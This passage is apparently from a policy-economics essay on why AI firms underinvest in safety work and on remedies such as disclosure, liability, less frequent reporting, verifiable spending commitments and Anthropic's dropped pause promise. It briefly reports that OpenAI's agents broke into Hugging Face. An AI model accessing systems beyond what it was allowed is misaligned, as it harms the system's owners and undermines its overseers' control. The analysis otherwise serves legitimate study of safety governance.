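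Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and getting ahead of safety brings a constant annual risk of disaster. If that risk exceeds 10%, both firms earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead, but Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is easier to sustain when firms put more weight on future profits. Managers who care too much about this year's results could therefore cause a cautious industry to start racing.

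### How each cause makes the other worse

In the worked example, the manager rejects safety work unless each dollar spent saves the firm $1.87. Each dollar must therefore avert about $3.75 of total harm if the firm bears half of the harm, and $18.75 if it bears a tenth. Patient owners would require $2 and $10 in those two cases.

Fixing one problem therefore makes fixing the other more important. Making the manager patient adds 72 to her spending when φ is 0.5, but would add 286 if the firm already bore all the harm.

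A similar multiplication occurs in Gan's model. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the losses its speed imposes on the group, so its impatience has three times the effect. If pressure from investors raised the companies' discount rate from 0.25% to 1% a month, a racing company's hurdle for accepting delay would rise by 0.0225, compared with 0.0075 under a common rule.

### What cancer trials show about long delays

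Even a patient company might neglect research with distant benefits, so neglect alone doesn't show that a company is short-sighted. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this problem in cancer drugs in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* A trial of a drug for late-stage cancer usually ends sooner than one for early-stage cancer or prevention, because researchers don't have to wait as long to see whether patients live longer. They found that private companies invest less where the wait is longer, and that the life-years at stake appear large.

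Drug companies may run too few long trials because they are short-sighted or because the patent system discourages such trials. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before trials begin. A drug that needs five years of trials then has 15 years of protected sales, while one that needs 15 years of trials has only five. Even a perfectly patient company would prefer the first drug if the two were otherwise equally valuable. We therefore can't infer from the shortage of long trials how much short-sightedness contributes.

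Long-range alignment research has a similar problem even where patents play no part. If a method takes ten years to become useful, competitors will probably have read about it or hired its inventors by then, so the company that paid for it will capture little of the benefit. A long delay can therefore lower φ as well as discourage an impatient manager. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists time lags and externalities as separate reasons for companies to underinvest, but the cancer research suggests they can be hard to separate in practice.

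### How could researchers tell the causes apart?

The 2025 report also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so researchers have yet to run the best available tests. They could start by checking when hidden safety spending falls. If short horizons cause the underinvestment, this spending should dip before funding rounds, reporting dates and share sales, then recover. If the only cause is that the harm falls on others, a company has no reason to time its cuts this way, because others bear the same harm in every month.

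It would be worth checking whether Anthropic's hidden safety work dips just before the dates in 2027 when its restrictions on share sales end. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the company's work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Repeated dips before such dates would count against that promise. A dip after a competitor's release would be harder to interpret, because it might reflect either a race for customers or a wish to reassure investors.

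A change in liability would test whether the underinvestment comes from harm that falls on others. Suppose a new law raised φ from 0.1 to 0.2 in the worked example. The owners' preferred budget would rise from 100 to 400, and the manager's spending from 28.4 to 114. Both would quadruple, so a strong response would show that the firm had been ignoring harm to others, but not whether its manager was also short-sighted. The lawsuit that Moran mentions could provide such a test if a ruling exposed some developers to larger claims than others. Higher liability should have little effect on work that prevents only the largest disasters, since the owners would lose everything in those anyway.

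Researchers could also check whether owners with longer horizons spend more on safety. The earlier evidence on private-equity buyouts doesn't settle this, because those owners plan to resell within a few years. After the buyouts, safety improved where companies bore part of the harm and worsened at nursing homes, where patients bore most of it.

Anthropic's founders aren't a clean test of the two explanations either, because they control a majority of the votes but own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the board insisted on safety work that even a patient investor would reject as unprofitable, that would suggest it was trying to account for harm that falls on others.

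### Which remedy fits which cause?

Better disclosure and rules that make executives hold their shares for longer address the horizon gap. If φ is 0.1 in the worked example, closing that gap completely would still leave spending 9,900 below the level that is best for society.

Liability and compulsory insurance would make companies take into account more of the harm to others, up to what they and their insurers can pay. Beyond that point, a government would have to require safety work or fund it. Jones raised the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research. Tsoy found that minimum safety standards increase investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power could help or hurt, depending on whether extra compute improves safety faster than it improves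 performance.

These measures can still reduce risk less than expected if companies are racing. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their original speed. But they respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66%. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expected it to have little effect on the race.

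In the model, a limit that binds every company would do much more than restraint by one. Zvi took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, though it announced a delay in November without waiting for a common rule. Gan also found that companies would slow down if they all published their capability research at once, because none could then get ahead. He acknowledged that in practice companies would keep some findings private and foreign competitors would read the rest.

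To encourage research that takes too long to pay off, Budish and colleagues considered targeted subsidies, changes to patents, and measures of success available sooner than patient survival. An early test that reliably predicted whether an alignment method would work on much more capable models would make the research more attractive to owners with long and short horizons alike. The test would have to be one that companies couldn't pass simply by training for it.

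## Would disclosure or binding commitments protect safety spending?

Managers in Stein's model cut spending that investors can't see because investors wouldn't believe a bare promise to keep it up. An AI company could try to fix this by publishing its safety spending and the results, letting outsiders inspect the work, or committing to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety. The table compares these remedies.

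| Remedy | What it reveals | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the amount | The size of the budget | Count ordinary work as safety |
| Publishing safety results | Part of the outcome, mostly small and frequent failures | Choose easy tests, train for them, or stop looking for faults |
| Outside verification | The amount, and perhaps the quality | Choose a lenient inspector or restrict access |
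| A promised minimum share | Nothing, unless somebody checks it | Relabel work, shrink the total, or fund useless projects |

The simplest way to get around a disclosure rule is to relabel other spending as safety. AI companies already pay people to fix bugs, block abusive accounts and make models follow instructions, and a company could count all of that as safety under a loose definition. In the earlier worked example, the firm does best by spending $100 million on hidden safety work, but its manager spends $28.4 million. Suppose she now has to publish the figure, and reports $100 million by including $71.6 million of ordinary product work. If investors believed her, she would be $32.7 million better off than if she had spent the full amount on safety. But investors know she has reason to relabel, so they ignore the figure, and she still spends $28.4 million.

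Published results are more informative about quality, but publishing them can penalise the companies that look hardest for problems, as happens with cyber breaches. An inspector can allow for this by asking how each company searched. She can also check whether the published budget is accurate, so outside verification makes the other remedies more useful.

### What happened when mines reported their safety records to investors

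Some of the best evidence that publishing safety results changes behaviour comes from US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, could test whether it matters that investors find them in the documents they normally read.

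They compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Under the new rule, the registered companies' mines had fewer injuries and received fewer citations for breaking safety rules. In a working-paper version covering 151 registered owners, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

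A company could lower its injury count by not recording injuries, but it can't lower its citation count this way, because government inspectors issue the citations. Labour productivity also fell, which suggests that the companies gave up some output to make their mines safer.

Investors seem to have reacted to the disclosures. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that a company lost 0.39% of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion. Inspectors issue these orders when a mine could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. A manager who cares about today's share price would therefore have a reason to spend money on safety.

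This remedy suits mines unusually well because accidents are frequent enough to track and inspectors apply the same rules at every mine. AI companies have no comparable inspectors, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about their safety work. A similar rule might make AI companies more careful about the incidents they have to report without protecting long-range alignment research.

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules also concern results and procedures. A listed company must report a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to investors). Each year, it must also describe how it manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them. It does not have to disclose what it spends on security. The company judges for itself whether a breach is material, and the earlier evidence suggests that managers tend to withhold the worst attacks. The yearly description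 is even weaker evidence, since a company with a poor security team can describe the same committees and procedures as one with a good team.

### Would less frequent reporting make managers more patient?

If quarterly figures encourage managers to cut hidden work, regulators might do more good by requiring those figures less often. The SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) uses these changes to study how more frequent reporting affects investment.

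They found a large fall in investment, which the Cato Institute summarised as 1.7% of total assets, or 22% of investment. The firms' operating efficiency and sales growth later declined, which fits myopia better than the view that frequent reporting only made managers cut waste. Edmans and colleagues cited other studies with similar findings. In one, firms that issued quarterly earnings forecasts did less research. In another, firms in European countries with quarterly reporting behaved more short-sightedly than those in countries with half-yearly reporting.

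British evidence is less encouraging. The UK dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2014, and academics found no major differences in financial performance at companies that chose half-yearly reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no clear effect on investment when the UK introduced quarterly reporting in 2007.

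The two countries' rules differed, though. The British rule required only a short statement, which could be mostly words, so it may have put less pressure on managers than full quarterly accounts. Few British companies stopped quarterly reporting when it became optional; Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) puts the share below 10%. The British evidence therefore shows that an optional change may do little, but it can't show what would happen if most companies reported less often.

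In Edmans and colleagues' model, a company may find it hard to stop reporting quarterly. A manager may plan to publish nothing between half-yearly reports, but after a good quarter she will want to announce her results. Investors then take silence as a sign of a bad quarter, so even managers with mediocre results publish them. Edmans and colleagues concluded that a government could sometimes help by limiting what companies disclose. In practice, silence is not always so damaging. About half of Europe's listed companies report only half-yearly, according to Dorsey, a US law firm.

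On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting US companies choose half-yearly reports. Concern about short-termism was one of its reasons, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework*. Companies would choose once a year and could not switch mid-year. The SEC received more than 5,000 comments. The rule was still a proposal on 23 November, when A&O Shearman wrote in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) that it expected final versions of some major SEC proposals in early 2027. Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

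Even if the SEC adopts the rule, Anthropic may not be able to use it immediately, because Nasdaq also requires quarterly figures, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) points out. Companies that opted out of quarterly reporting could also keep announcing quarterly results voluntarily, and Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* notes that lenders will still demand frequent updates.

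Half-yearly reporting would probably do little for alignment research. It would help a project that pays off after five months, because the cost and the benefit could appear in the same report. Research that might avert harm in five years would look like pure cost in both quarterly and half-yearly reports. With fewer reports, investors would also learn more from each one, so a manager might make deeper cuts beforehand. In the earlier comparison, a private company's deep cut before a single funding round did more damage than a listed company's small cuts all year.

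Other SEC proposals could leave investors knowing less about the pressure on managers. A&O Shearman describes one that would give every newly listed company at least five years before the full disclosure rules applied. Anthropic would apparently qualify despite its size. It might not have to explain in detail how it sets executives' pay until late 2031, and pay is one of the few clues outsiders have to the executives' price weight. Another proposal would end shareholders' right under federal law to put proposals on a company's ballot, such as a request for a safety budget.

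The SEC is unlikely to require such a budget itself. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Yet the mine-safety rule helped miners by changing what companies did.

### Do AI laws make companies reveal safety spending?

AI laws require companies to publish a good deal about their safety procedures, but not their safety budgets.

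| Law | Applies from | What large developers must do | The closest it comes to safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents | The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No duty to publish a budget |
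| The EU's AI Act | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | A voluntary code asks companies to give risk staff enough people, money and computing power |

The EU's code comes closest to addressing the problem, because a company that underfunded its safety team would break its promise. But the company makes the first judgement about how much spending is enough, and it does not have to publish the amount.

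IFP, a US innovation policy think tank, found that US federal and state law requires AI companies to publish very little about how they divide their compute. It also noted that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. IFP wants companies to publish a breakdown of their compute voluntarily. Its suggested categories separate several kinds of training from commercial use but don't separate safety from capability, so a company could follow this advice without revealing the share it uses for safety.

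Under SB 53, a company could make a promise more binding by writing a minimum safety budget into its published framework. California could then fine it up to $1 million for each violation. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the change would be visible, unlike a quiet refusal to give a team its compute. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, including employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger. An employee who reported only that her team had lost a tenth of its budget might not qualify.

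Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, companies would send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Officials would learn more about safety results, but they still might not learn how much a company had spent to achieve them.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. It proposes laws that would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of them. Governments would also be able to block dangerous models. The rules would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A good evaluator might notice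 that a company's safety work had become worse, but might not find out whether a budget cut was the cause, because the proposal's outline does not require companies to publish safety budgets.

An auditor working under September's White House accord could ask to see the safety budget, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse without breaking the law.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

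Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not meet the old standards in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capability levels that required protection from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection so soon without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it nearly to a halt. He believed some competitors would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

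He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. More than nine months after Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons, and despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high. A company that paused amid such uncertainty might seem to be raising a false alarm.

His most interesting reason concerns the company's own measurements. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds, the policy would require a very damaging pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements. A company that makes its own measurements has a reason to distort them if an unfavourable result would do it serious harm. An independent evaluator would reduce this temptation. Karnofsky's remedy of removing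 the automatic pause also reduces it, but gives up the promise to pause.

Critics feared that Anthropic was encouraging a race to the bottom by being the first to abandon the promise, and that a flexible policy would leave more room for motivated reasoning. Karnofsky replied that no leading AI company would have paused for long on its own because of such a policy, so admitting this did little harm. He acknowledged that the new policy requires Anthropic to publish risk reports and a safety roadmap but cannot ensure that they are good. He expected outsiders to put some pressure on companies by comparing their documents.

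Anthropic judged its own compliance with the old promise and could rewrite the policy, so the promise was never a *verifiable commitment*, meaning one whose fulfilment outsiders can check and whose breach carries a penalty. The policy also let Anthropic drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Outsiders therefore lost less protection than the word "pause" suggests. Even so, the critics have a point, because a company is most likely to abandon such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when outsiders need it most. The Decoder reported that Anthropic later supported giving the world a verifiable option to slow or pause AI development. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view, because a verifiable pause could bind competitors too.

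Even an imperfect promise can protect hidden work inside a company. Karnofsky believed that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. Karnofsky had worked on the policy he was judging, but he also listed its failures.

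One of those failures resembles the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, and Karnofsky worried that the company had underinvested in more routine security as a result. He concluded that promises work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable and will still be worth pursuing later. Long-range alignment research is hard to promise in this way because nobody can be sure which results are achievable, so a company could more easily commit resources to it than promise specific results.

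### What would make a promised share checkable?

In the best-known proposal of this kind, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders in 2023 to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute for safety, the share Anthropic estimated for one week. To actually raise that share to a third without buying more chips, it would have to move about 27 units from other research to safety. It could report the same share by relabelling those 27 units, or 29% of its other research, as safety. It could also reclassify half of its other research as "product development", which would raise the reported safety share from 6% to 11% without changing anyone's work.

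Nobody has shown that a third is the right share, but a minimum can be quite wrong and still help. In the worked example, the firm's net gain is 78.2 when the manager cuts safety spending to 28.4. If a rule forced her to spend 200, twice the best amount, the net gain would be 82.8. This assumes she spends the money on useful safety work, but a manager who resented the rule might hire weak researchers or buy unnecessary compute.

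A checkable promise needs to define which projects count, how to treat work that serves both safety and capability, what the total includes, and over what period the company must reach the promised share. OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked a schedule, and OpenAI never published the total to which the 20% applied. A target of one third for "safety and ethical use" is also so broad that a company could meet it while neglecting alignment. A smaller minimum for long-range alignment research would be easier to check and would protect the work that is hardest to observe.

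The company would then need records that it can't easily change later. Before each computing job runs, it could log the job's purpose and the team that requested it. Staff records would cover the alignment research that uses little compute. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen thought achievable in such logs would matter much less for a promised share of one third than for a share as small as Anthropic's. IFP has proposed that government and industry develop better verification technology together, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify.

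The logs need an independent reader. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could sample computing jobs, interview researchers and find out which compute requests executives refused. They could also ask whether the safety team was doing good work, which can't be determined from the logs alone. Their independence would depend on who chose them, who paid them and whether they could publish an unwelcome finding. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show why the right to publish matters. Both promises are too recent to have much of a record.

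IFP recommends something similar for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The centre would place staff inside AI companies and could pay for alignment teams' compute. A company can't save money by cutting work that the government pays for, and the government could demand to see the results. But the company might then spend less of its own money on alignment.

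Finally, the expected penalty for breaking the promise must exceed the gain. The manager in the worked example gains $32.7 million by cutting safety spending. The penalty would have to cost her at least $65.4 million if evaluators had a one-in-two chance of catching her, and at least $327 million if they had a one-in-ten chance. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly affect her decision. Anthropic's proposal to link penalties to worldwide revenue is more realistic. A fine of 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $330 million, although a company of that size would probably also gain more from a cut.

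A fine on the company may still come too late to affect a manager who sells her shares before the evaluators find the cut, because the remaining shareholders would pay her part. A board could prevent this by holding back some of executives' shares for several years and cancelling them if the company missed its promised minimum.
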